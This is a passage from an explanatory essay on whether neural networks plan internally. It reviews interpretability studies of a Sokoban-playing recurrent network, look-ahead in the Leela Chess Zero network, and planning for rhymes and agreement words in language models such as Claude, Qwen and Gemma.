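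To check these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped what the channels had carried over between steps. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the network's success rate by 58 per cent, while wiping the other 37 cut it by 10 per cent. Wiping a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41 per cent. Editing the path channels directly also redirected the player more reliably than editing through probes, which had given some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

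The network updates its channels with *kernels*, small blocks of weights that combine the values on a square and its eight neighbours. It applies the same kernels everywhere on the board. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets and start a path beside them. Others extend a path by one square, either forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Kernels that continue in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn a corner, so paths stay straight where possible.

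Walls put negative values into the path channels. The kernels that extend a path also carry these negative values back along it, which erases the path's last few steps. Channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, and usually only the strongest stays active.

A small invented level shows how these parts work together. The empty squares are floor, and there is wall all round the outside:

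| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | player | | | wall | wall |
| **2** | | box | | | wall |
| **3** | wall | wall | | wall | wall |
| **4** | wall | wall | | wall | wall |
| **5** | wall | wall | target | wall | wall |

The player has to push the box right once and then down three times. Pushing it right twice would trap it in d2 forever. In simplified form, the network might work out the route like this:

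| Round | Path from the box | Path from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Right" appears on b2 | "Down" appears on c4 |
| 2 | "Right" spreads to c2 | "Down" spreads to c3 |
| 3 | "Right" spreads to d2 | "Down" reaches c2, but "right" is stronger there and suppresses it |
| 4 | A negative value from the wall at e2 erases "right" on d2 | No change |
| 5 | The negative value reaches c2 and weakens "right" | "Down" takes over on c2 |

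The arrow on b2 remains because it now leads into the path from the target, joining the two halves of the plan and completing it.

In the real network these steps overlap and the values change gradually, but Taufeeque and colleagues observed the same sequence in a level of 20 by 20 squares. A planned path ran into a wall, its last steps faded, and a different turning replaced them. When they made the negative values at that wall positive, the path wasn't erased and the finished plan went straight through the wall. They repeated the change at similar moments in 512 levels. It prevented the erasure in 85 per cent of cases in the channels for later moves, and in 49 per cent in the channels for the next few moves, where negative values also have other uses.

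### Is this a search?

The network carries out all three of Sourbut's steps. Its kernels propose pieces of path from every box and target at once. Promotion happens as the values on those paths rise and fall. To act, the network uses a few more channels to pick out the arrow on the player's own square, and its last layers turn that arrow into a move. Editing those channels changed the next move as intended 99 per cent of the time.

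Unlike the courier with the map, however, the network doesn't compare the lengths of whole routes. Directions compete on individual squares, and Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels keep track of a route's length. They gave the network two unfinished routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of complete. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. It normally finds short routes because they tend to connect first.

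In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. They had failed to find a number that represented each plan's value, and the levels that needed more thinking time weren't the ones on which A* had to examine more positions. A year later, a team with several of the same members described a two-way search with backtracking. If directions compete square by square, there may be no score for a whole plan that a probe could have found, which would help to explain the apparent change of mind.

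Under the definitions used here, the network deliberates and carries out an inner search. It also plans in a fairly narrow sense, in that it forms sequences of future pushes and drops those that would run into a wall or fail to reach a target. Its kernels encode where a push in each direction takes a box, which is part of a model of the game, though nobody trained the network to predict this.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, which by Hubinger and colleagues' definition must have an explicit objective as well as a search. They argue that the values in the path channels act as a learned measure of how good each move is, which differs slightly from the training reward because it ignores the penalty for long routes. The network does search, but an explicit objective is harder to find in it. The preference for getting boxes onto targets is spread over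 kernels that start paths at targets and stop them at walls. If a target moves, the paths start from its new position, so the network is retargetable to that extent. A different kind of goal, such as keeping boxes away from targets, would probably need different kernels.

The mechanism fits the view that deliberation is assembled from reactions. Each kernel makes a fixed response to a few neighbouring squares, as an ant does to a trail, and many such responses together produce the comparison of routes. Robinson and colleagues' bridge-building animats also found their way by spreading activity across a grid, but their designers had fixed the weights in advance, whereas this network learned them by gradient descent. The suppression between competing directions appeared quite suddenly during training. It was absent after 10 million moves and in place after 19 million, less than 1 per cent of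 the way through, and then slowly grew stronger.

Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the player decides to leave one box and work on another. They also found that a small change, such as moving the player by one square, sometimes switches the network to a different plan for no good reason.

### Larger boards and moving walls

A procedure for finding routes should work on levels unlike those in training, and this one partly does. Guez and colleagues tested their network with seven boxes instead of four, and its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent. Bush and colleagues added walls in the middle of a game, and the arrows changed to go round them. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to it in only some levels. The network also drew routes on boards with no player, though these sometimes disappeared after a while.

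The network does worse on larger boards. Its last part accepts only boards of the original size, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with a simple readout of the next move. They then tested the network on levels from outside the training set. It solved 221 of the 486 levels that fitted within the original size, but only 64 of the 484 that were both taller and wider. Some of that drop may be because the larger levels are harder puzzles.

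A simpler test removes this doubt. A board with one long zigzag path leaves hardly anything to decide. The network solved zigzags on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on every larger one, no matter how much computing time it was given.

The network fails on large zigzags because the values in its path channels fade as a path gets longer, and training on small boards never required very long paths. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the paths by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25. This is good evidence that they had understood the mechanism, because they used it to work out which weights to change. But the need for a repair shows that the network is far from a general route-finder like breadth-first search, which doesn't become less reliable as paths get longer. Increasing the weights further didn't solve the problem,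 because the paths could get stuck in loops and the values could become chaotic.

### How much the grid helped

The network's architecture suits Sokoban unusually well. Its kernels move values between neighbouring squares, much as a push moves a box to the next square. Because the network applies the same kernels everywhere, it only has to learn how to extend a path once, and can then repeat the operation many times before and between moves. Sokoban also marks both ends of every route, which makes it easy to search from either direction.

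Even Vendrov thought search was more likely in conditions like these, where the mazes keep changing and the network can loop. The recurrent network without a board-shaped memory also met these conditions, but it solved far fewer levels and did no better with extra time. So the layout of the memory seems to matter a great deal.

Looping may matter less. Bush and colleagues trained a network with 24 blocks of layers and no memory between moves. Its arrows for the boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and those for the player up to about the sixteenth, as if the network were refining one plan from block to block. Editing the arrows in the first block redirected the player in most cases. The researchers call these results preliminary, and this network also processes the board as a grid.

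Bush and colleagues found weaker signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player as it eats food in a maze. The probes that had worked in Sokoban found little. Probes for where the player would go in the next 16 moves did better, and the paths they showed often led to a nearby pill or a ghost that the player could eat. They didn't report editing these paths, so it isn't clear whether the network uses them.

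Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, extending kernels and competition between directions in four more networks that they trained from different random weights. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single training run, but all five networks had the same design and played the same game. A mechanism like this suits chess less well, because a bishop can cross the board in one move and an opponent replies.

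## Does a chess network look ahead or recognise patterns?

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. It combines a neural network with a hand-written search algorithm. Researchers can switch the search off and have the network choose a move in one forward pass. Unlike the Sokoban network, Leela's network can't loop or gain computing time by making extra moves, so any look-ahead has to happen within a fixed number of layers.

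Leela's early networks passed information between neighbouring squares, as the Sokoban network does. According to Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), a post from the engine's developers, they often missed ideas involving squares that are far apart. The developers moved to transformers in 2022. Matovic, in *Lc0 Blog Post*, quotes their finding that the strongest of these, BT4, is nearly 300 Elo points stronger without search than the best network of the old kind. (A player with a 300-point lead can expect to score about 85 per cent.)

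A transformer carries information between squares through *attention heads*. For every pair of squares, however far apart, a head computes a number that controls how much information passes from one to the other. The network in most studies of Leela has 15 layers with 24 heads each. Its *policy output* gives every legal move a probability, and its *value output* estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The policy output scores a move using only the network's activity at the squares where the piece starts and lands.

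### Training on the results of a search

The Sokoban network learned from rewards alone, but Leela's policy output learns from a search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the process. Leela plays games against itself, and before each move it explores a tree of possible continuations. It follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a new position, evaluates that position with the network, and starts again from the top. At each branching point it takes the move with the highest value of

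Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has found beyond that move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the move's probability from the policy output, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total number of tries for all the moves at that point. The factor c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

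Suppose the policy output gives a quiet move a probability of 90 per cent and a sacrifice 10 per cent, but the search finds that the quiet move is worth 0.1 and the sacrifice 0.5. If c is 2, about 675 of the first 800 visits go to the sacrifice. Each move's share of the visits becomes its training target, so gradient descent raises the network's probability for the sacrifice from 10 per cent towards 84 per cent.

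Through training on many positions, the network learns to produce in one pass roughly what the search needed hundreds of passes to find. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a network that learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network. Look-ahead inside it would therefore be weak evidence that gradient descent produces look-ahead unaided, because every training update pushed the network towards the conclusions of a real search.

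However, the target gives only each move's share of the visits, not the lines that the search followed. In the town of couriers, this is like training a newcomer on the table that a clerk filled in using a map. The newcomer might learn to trace routes, or might just get very good at remembering the table.

The network plays well without search. A bot running a slightly smaller version earned a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. In a post with the same title as the paper, Erik Jenner (2024) guesses that the network would have a rating of around 2400 from FIDE, the international chess federation. Sandmann and colleagues ran the network against other bots on Lichess, and by October 2026 its ratings were between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time limit. Lc0 (2024) tested its networks on 1,000 puzzles, and the one used in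 these studies did about as well as a network that DeepMind had trained to play without search.

### Evidence from future squares

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6 (the first move), Black has to capture it with a pawn (the reply), and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4 (the follow-up).

Many puzzles are easy to solve by recognising a familiar shape, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. The researchers therefore removed any puzzle in which a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave one of the player's moves more than a 10 per cent chance. They also removed puzzles that the full network failed, because they couldn't know which line it might have been analysing, and puzzles where the opponent's reply was hard to predict. That left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent of the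 original set.

For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but barely affected the tiny network's choice. They then ran the full network on the original board, but replaced its activity on one square in one layer with its activity from the altered board. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the full network assigned to the winning move.

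In layer 10, replacing the activity on the square where the follow-up would land lowered the log odds of the first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Replacing it on the most influential other square on each board, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square itself, lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37. In the example, replacing the activity on h4 makes the network less likely to move its knight to g6, though no rook has gone to h4 yet.

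The researchers also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the follow-up's landing square back to the first move's. They set the strength of that one connection to zero, leaving the network's other connections of this kind, about 1.5 million, unchanged. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, which would reduce a move's probability from 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less.

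Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles where a rook makes the follow-up move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing on information from the square where it lands. This lowered the log odds of the first move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles that continued beyond the follow-up. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to work out what the rook would attack from its new square.

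A probe predicted where the follow-up move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

Most of these results are stronger for sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved there. The two squares match in only 47 per cent of the original puzzles, and the effects are much weaker when they differ.

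Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play in each puzzle, and say they did not test whether the network compares several. Jenner describes how a network could look ahead without comparing lines, by following one promising line and, if that turns out badly, falling back on a move that generally looks safe. He suspected that Leela sometimes compares lines, but had only anecdotal evidence.

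### Longer lines and two good moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer lines and found information about positions up to seven moves ahead. This count includes both players' moves and starts with the move the network is about to make, so the seventh is the player's own fourth move. Probes became less accurate with distance, and for the seventh move they did only modestly better than probes on a random network. Replacing the activity on the squares where later moves land also affected the choice of first move, though how much depended on the type of puzzle.

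The head in layer 12 can carry information back from the player's third move as well as the second, mainly when the opponent has just captured on the square where the player last moved. So the network reuses a mechanism for different points in a line, which would be surprising if it had memorised each combination separately. But the mechanism is quite specialised. The head matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in lines that don't.

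Cruz then collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network gave a probability of around half. Disturbing the square where one line's follow-up move would land often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that later moves in two different lines can affect the same decision. It doesn't show that the network compares the lines in a separate step, because probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so lowering one move's probability raises the other's.

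Cruz admits he can't definitively tell whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A chess player on LessWrong had already challenged Jenner and colleagues on the same point.

### Could it all be patterns?

The critic argued that the network may have learned *multi-move patterns*. It might first learn that moving a knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file. Later it might learn exceptions, such as when an enemy knight guards h4. Either way, the choice would depend on h4 and on what a rook there would attack. Disturbing h4 would therefore weaken the network's preference for the knight move even if the network never considered what came next.

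Looking ahead and recognising patterns should lead to different moves in unfamiliar positions. Suppose no training game contained a bishop that could drop back to h6 and block the rook's checkmate. A network that had learned only the pattern and its known exceptions would still play the knight move. A network that looked ahead could find the block by combining learned information about bishop moves and checks. The critic pointed out that people use multi-move patterns too, and would play the knight move in a fast game without calculating.

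Jenner replied that the two explanations lie on a continuum. A network could learn the pattern for these exact squares, for their mirror image on the other side of the board, for any piece that captures on g6, or for rook checkmates in general. Each of these patterns looks more like a general procedure than the one before. He places Leela somewhere in the middle, because it uses the same heads to consider future moves in a wide range of positions.

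### A test with composed puzzles

In September 2024 the critic published a test using chess problems composed by people. Stored patterns should be less useful for these problems, because composers like to hide the solution behind an unlikely first move and their positions often look unlike those in real games. From 193,704 problems on the website of a German association for chess composition, the critic kept 1,895 that followed the normal rules and had a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were checkmates in fewer than ten moves.

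The network found the first move in slightly more than half of the problems. The critic argued that if it did so by looking ahead, longer checkmates should be harder for it, as they are for people. But the network solved the longer ones more often. The critic's explanation was that composers of short problems have to fit all their surprise into the first move or two.

The value output gave similar results. A person who finds a forced checkmate becomes confident of winning, but when the network found the right move, its estimated chance of a win stayed near 40 per cent, however many moves the checkmate took. When it chose a wrong move, the estimate was around 30 per cent. When White was far behind in pieces, the average estimate fell to zero, even in problems that the network solved. It is fair to test the value output because the NeurIPS version of Jenner and colleagues' paper presents its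 evidence as look-ahead in the policy and value network.

The flat results for long checkmates are weak evidence about whether the network looks ahead. The longest line Cruz tested was seven turns, but a checkmate in five moves takes nine, so a network that looked only seven turns ahead could not reach the end of a checkmate in five or in eight. Short checkmates are a better test because a checkmate in two takes only three turns, and a network that reliably looked that far ahead should solve more of these than of the long ones.

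Jenner answered that the problems may be too hard. The network might often choose the right first move because it looks natural, without calculating why it works, and so not predict a win. His team had tried to avoid this by removing every puzzle that the tiny network could solve. The critic had considered a similar filter, but expected people to object that it selected the puzzles that such networks are bad at.

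By the end of the exchange, Jenner and the critic agreed on a lot. Jenner thought most of the network's weights probably store knowledge and patterns, and that look-ahead might account for only a small part of its strength. The critic accepted that the results were consistent with a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally helps. But the critic also thought the test ruled out any substantial contribution from deliberate calculation, and Jenner thought that conclusion went too far.

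They still disagreed about whether there is a sharp boundary between recognising patterns and searching. The critic expects a network to lose much of its stored knowledge once it acquires a real search, because that knowledge becomes unnecessary, and doubts that this happened in Leela. Jenner sees a range from a lookup table to a search without any heuristics, with Leela far from both ends.

The critic also suggested retraining the network on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one of the kings. Look-ahead should carry over to this goal, whereas patterns for beating an opponent should be mostly useless. Jenner expected the network to learn helpmates faster than an untrained one would, but mainly because of something closer to pattern recognition, so even a clear result might not settle the argument.

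### Solutions found and then overridden

Sandmann and colleagues tested what the network would play if it stopped early, by passing the activity at a chosen point straight to the policy output and skipping the remaining layers. These players got stronger with depth, from about 350 Elo before the first layer to around 1,100 at layer 11 and 2,268 at the end. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a greedy capture to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and only at the end to the winning knight sacrifice.

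In many puzzles, though, the network chose the right move in a middle layer but a wrong one in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues used filters like those of Jenner and colleagues to collect 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. About 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network finally chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half end in checkmate.

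The network seems to look ahead in these puzzles too. The square where the follow-up move lands still has an unusually large effect, and probes predict that square with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

Some of the early successes have a simpler explanation than look-ahead. The middle layers favour aggressive moves, and more than three-quarters of the solutions begin with a check, so a simple preference for attacking would often give the right answer by luck. To test whether look-ahead was responsible, the researchers took puzzles that showed clear signs of it and in which the second-last layer still ranked the solution first. They then cut the single connection in layer 12 that carries information back from the follow-up move. In 30 per cent of these puzzles, that cut alone meant the solution no longer ranked first. In those cases at least, the network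 found the solution partly by looking ahead, but its final output was a different move.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network favoured safety. They used formulas from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish to measure how each layer's favoured moves affected qualities such as king safety. Early and middle layers tended to favour attacking moves, while late layers tended to favour cautious ones.

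They then added a fixed pattern of activity to layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but no longer solved 129 others. Random patterns of activity helped much less.

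This is good evidence that caution causes many of the errors. But with the change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than recover answers the network had already found. Puzzle solutions tend to be sacrifices, so almost any change that makes the network more aggressive should help. The researchers checked for this and found that steering against the opponent's threats worked better than its connection with captures, checks and sacrifices would predict.

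The training target doesn't explain the network's caution. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search spent an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits on the solution. If those positions had come up in training, gradient descent would have pushed the network towards the right move. The network may have learned from ordinary games that sacrifices usually fail, and applied that lesson where it doesn't hold. The lesson is useful overall, since the last layer, where most of the overriding happens, adds about 600 Elo points to the network's strength.

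Turning the external search back on largely fixes the problem. The engine finds the first move in 54 per cent of the forgotten puzzles when limited to eight positions per move, and in 92 per cent when limited to 128.

### A missed checkmate in one

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined the stronger BT4 network. They trained simpler components to imitate each of its layers. These components use *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often have a recognisable meaning, such as "one of my pawns is here". The researchers switched features off one at a time to find those that affect the probability of a given move, and called this set the move's pathway.

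The pathways for the network's top two moves shared only 7 per cent of their features on average. When the network strongly favoured one move, the overlap fell to 1.6 per cent. In those positions, switching off a feature changed later features on the same pathway by 67 per cent on average, but changed those on the other move's pathway by only about 2 per cent.

So the network appears to assess its candidate moves largely in parallel. The policy output then weighs the moves against each other by turning their scores into probabilities. The design encourages this separation, because each move's score depends only on its start and end squares. Separate pathways don't have to involve look-ahead, since a network that scored each move by rules of thumb could have them too.

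Lin and colleagues looked closely at a position where White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move only 28.8 per cent and preferred a pawn capture. The researchers then removed White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, and in a separate test switched off the feature that detects it:

| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | Pawn feature switched off |
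|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues trace the hesitation to the network giving too much weight to defence. With the pawn in place, features for protecting the queen and king favour a more cautious move. The finding comes from a single position, but it fits the preference for safety that Sandmann and colleagues found in an older Leela network.

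BT4 did use the facts that make the move checkmate. One of its features marks squares that an enemy rook defends, and this feature was inactive on h7. When the researchers copied the feature's activity from a neighbouring square to h7, as if a rook could recapture the queen, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 per cent. This was a sensible response to the changed representation of the opponent's defences, but BT4 had preferred another move even when that representation was correct.

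### What kind of process this is

In sharp tactical positions, Leela's network looks ahead in the sense used here. It represents future moves, and interfering with those representations changes the move it chooses. The multi-move-pattern account is consistent with this, because a pattern that includes the rook's move to h4 also represents a future move. It is still unclear how well the ability extends to combinations unlike any in training.

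The network also deliberates, since it gives weights to several candidate moves and acts on the result. Cruz's puzzles with two good moves suggest that it sometimes weighs them partly by where they lead. It doesn't do this reliably, whereas a conventional search that tried every legal move and checked whether the opponent had a reply would never miss a checkmate in one. In Leela, look-ahead contributes to a move's score alongside many heuristics, which can outweigh it.

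This partly supports Vendrov's expectation that gradient descent would fill a fixed number of steps with heuristics. One reader of Jenner's post noted that DeepMind's network without search improved little beyond about eight layers, and suggested that training may not easily extend look-ahead across more layers. Jenner also thinks Leela's network probably doesn't contain a retargetable search.

It isn't known how much this look-ahead matters in ordinary play. Jenner says the mechanisms his team found seem much less common in random positions than in the selected puzzles. He also says much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal positions, where the advantages add up over a game.

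## Do language models plan before they write?

Leela's network learned from the results of a search, but a language model first learns from ordinary text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to make the token that came next more likely. This procedure does not explicitly require the model to work out how a sentence will end before beginning it.

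Predicting the next word well can still require preparing for a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word is probably "a" or "an", and the right choice depends on the word that follows, here "accountant". Training can also favour preparation much further in advance. A transformer can use its calculations from earlier words when it predicts a later one, so when training corrects the prediction of a word, it also adjusts the calculations at earlier positions. Training can therefore preserve a calculation that doesn't help predict the next word but helps predict the tenth word ahead.

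The pressure to prepare is weaker than it might be, though, because during this training the model always continues text that somebody else wrote. If it wrongly predicts "a", it is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so it never has to finish a sentence that it began badly. In 2024 Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan suggested that this weakens the training pressure to plan.

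A well-made sentence is weak evidence for or against planning. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a model that can write a sentence of a given length ending in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". For lengths up to ten words, it almost always gets the count exactly right. But the prompt supplies the last word, so the model might just count down and start working towards "telescope" when few words remain.

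### Rabbit or habit

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected it to write a sensible line and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

They broke the model's activity down into features, much as Lin and colleagues later did with a chess network, and traced the ones that led to "rabbit". At the line break before the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also strengthened features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like" earlier in the line.

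When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed along with its end. They then suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the last word when they did it at the line break, but not at any other position they tried.

In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the new line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. After a line about the moon's gentle light, the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", changing the earlier words to lead up to "green" rather than only replacing "night".

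The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed planned words in the rest, or the model may sometimes write without planning. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment on the same model, because its weights are private.

A different method has since given a similar result on a newer model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduces a system that turns a model's activity into sentences. For Claude Opus 4.6, these sentences describe an intention to end the carrot couplet with "rabbit". According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in such a description, converted both versions back into activity, and used the difference to steer the model. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time.

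### Why a readable word is not enough

Many earlier studies had only shown that a probe could read future words from a model's activity. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why this isn't evidence of planning. A probe could predict many future outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, because the current number determines all the rest, even though the model only has to add two each time.

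A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a children's story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from activity at the end of the prompt, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in almost every layer. They then replaced all the activity at that position with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other animal appeared less than 10 per cent of the time, and the original animal usually stayed.

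The models may have stored the same information at other positions too. But the wording before the animal's name also did little to indicate which animal was coming. One story introduced "a small, curious fox", and that description would fit many other animals.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for *latent planning*, which takes place in a model's internal activity and not in its written output:

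- *Forward planning:* the model has an internal representation of a later word or concept, and this representation causes the model to write it.
- *Backward planning:* the same representation causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" and later write "Austin" because of that representation, which meets the forward condition. But the model would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was called, so representing "Austin" doesn't affect the word that leads up to it, and the backward condition fails.

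These conditions are weaker than the earlier definition of planning, because a model could meet both while representing only one goal and no alternatives. Meeting them does show look-ahead, since a representation of a later word has to affect an earlier one.

### Which models meet the conditions

Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 family of open models, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and ran some behavioural tests on a 32-billion-weight version. In three of their tasks, the model must choose a small word that agrees with a later one. In one of these, the number of dogs falls from five to one, so the model has to write "there is" rather than "there are" before it writes "1".

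| Task | How well the models did | Effect of changing features for the later word |
|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | Over 80% correct on "an" only from 14 billion weights; the two smallest always wrote "a" | Strengthening them made "an" much more likely |
| "is" or "are" | Perfect on "is" from 8 billion weights | Strengthening them made "is" more likely |
| Spanish "el" or "la" | At most 60% correct on "la" at any size | Little effect, since few such features were active |

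Arithmetic errors don't fully explain the small models' failures. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, even the smallest models usually gave the correct number. When these models wrote the verb themselves, they produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number, but it didn't determine the verb that came before it.

The features for "accountant" might favour "an" directly, because the two words often appear together. To test this, the researchers strengthened those features while holding all the others fixed. The effect became much weaker, so the planned word seems to work mainly through other features that promote "a" or "an". This is good evidence for both conditions, but the planned word is only two words ahead.

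Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer distance. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme for about 60 per cent of first lines. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet, the two larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so they met the forward condition to some extent.

To test the backward condition, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the line the model wrote under the new rhyme's influence. They then compared how easily the model produced the new rhyme from each unfinished line. There was hardly any difference, so the model's changes to the line had done little to prepare for the new rhyme.

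The larger Qwen models mostly seem to write the second line with little planning for its ending. Near the end, features that detect that the line is about to finish direct attention back to the first line, where the model picks up the sound it has to match. When Hanna and Ameisen activated these features too soon, most of the models rhymed more than two words early, and one wrote "Beneath the gray lay stray".

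A few couplets did show preparation over a shorter range. For example, a feature for "night" could become active just before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features in ordinary stories, larger models more often wrote a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". Only a small share of the outputs made sense and contained both the intended word and wording that prepared for it.

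### Planning one token and improvising the next

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for planning in Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights, without choosing in advance how far ahead the planning should reach. In their test, a feature counts as planning if it promotes a later token and if weakening it changes the next token, changes at least one token between the next token and the later one, and makes the later token disappear. If the feature affects the later token only just before the model writes it, the model is improvising.

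Gemma completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the test. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word, where the sound of the first line combined with its theme of compulsion.

The researchers then examined 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. Their method found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and left the other 36 unclassified. In one of the planned tasks, the program had to sort pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that comes before the sorting rule. When the researchers weakened this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and its program failed.

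Another example is less convincing. The model used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 to compute a tetrahedral number. Nainani and colleagues traced its plan to write the "2" back to a first-layer feature on the word "find" in the prompt. But a transformer's activity at a word depends only on that word and earlier ones. The prompt apparently specified what to find only after the word "find", so the feature could hardly have been a plan for this formula. Weakening the feature may have disrupted the calculation in some other way.

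Nainani and colleagues also compared this model with its base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction training makes the model better at choosing between plans it could already form.

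### Present at the line break, but seldom used

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) directly compared the information a probe can read from a model with the information the model uses. They tested 14 models from three families on couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the upcoming rhyme better at the line break than at the first word of the new line.

They then replaced the activity at one position with activity from a poem that called for another rhyme. For example, the first line might end in "fright", while the other poem's line ended in "fear". If the replacement worked, the model would write something like "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when Ma and Rui replaced the activity in every layer:

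| Model | At the last word of the first line | At the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7 per cent at the line break. Only the largest Gemma model clearly used the information there, though a probe could find it in several others. The high figures for the last word don't show planning, because replacing the activity at "fright" with that at "fear" is almost the same as changing the word. A model that improvised would also follow the change when it used that word to find a rhyme.

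In the largest Gemma model, information about the rhyme moves from the line's last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of this movement to five attention heads. Replacing only what these heads carried produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. The result comes from only five pairs of poems, each sampled 20 times. It also doesn't show whether, at the line break, the model has chosen a particular word or only a sound.

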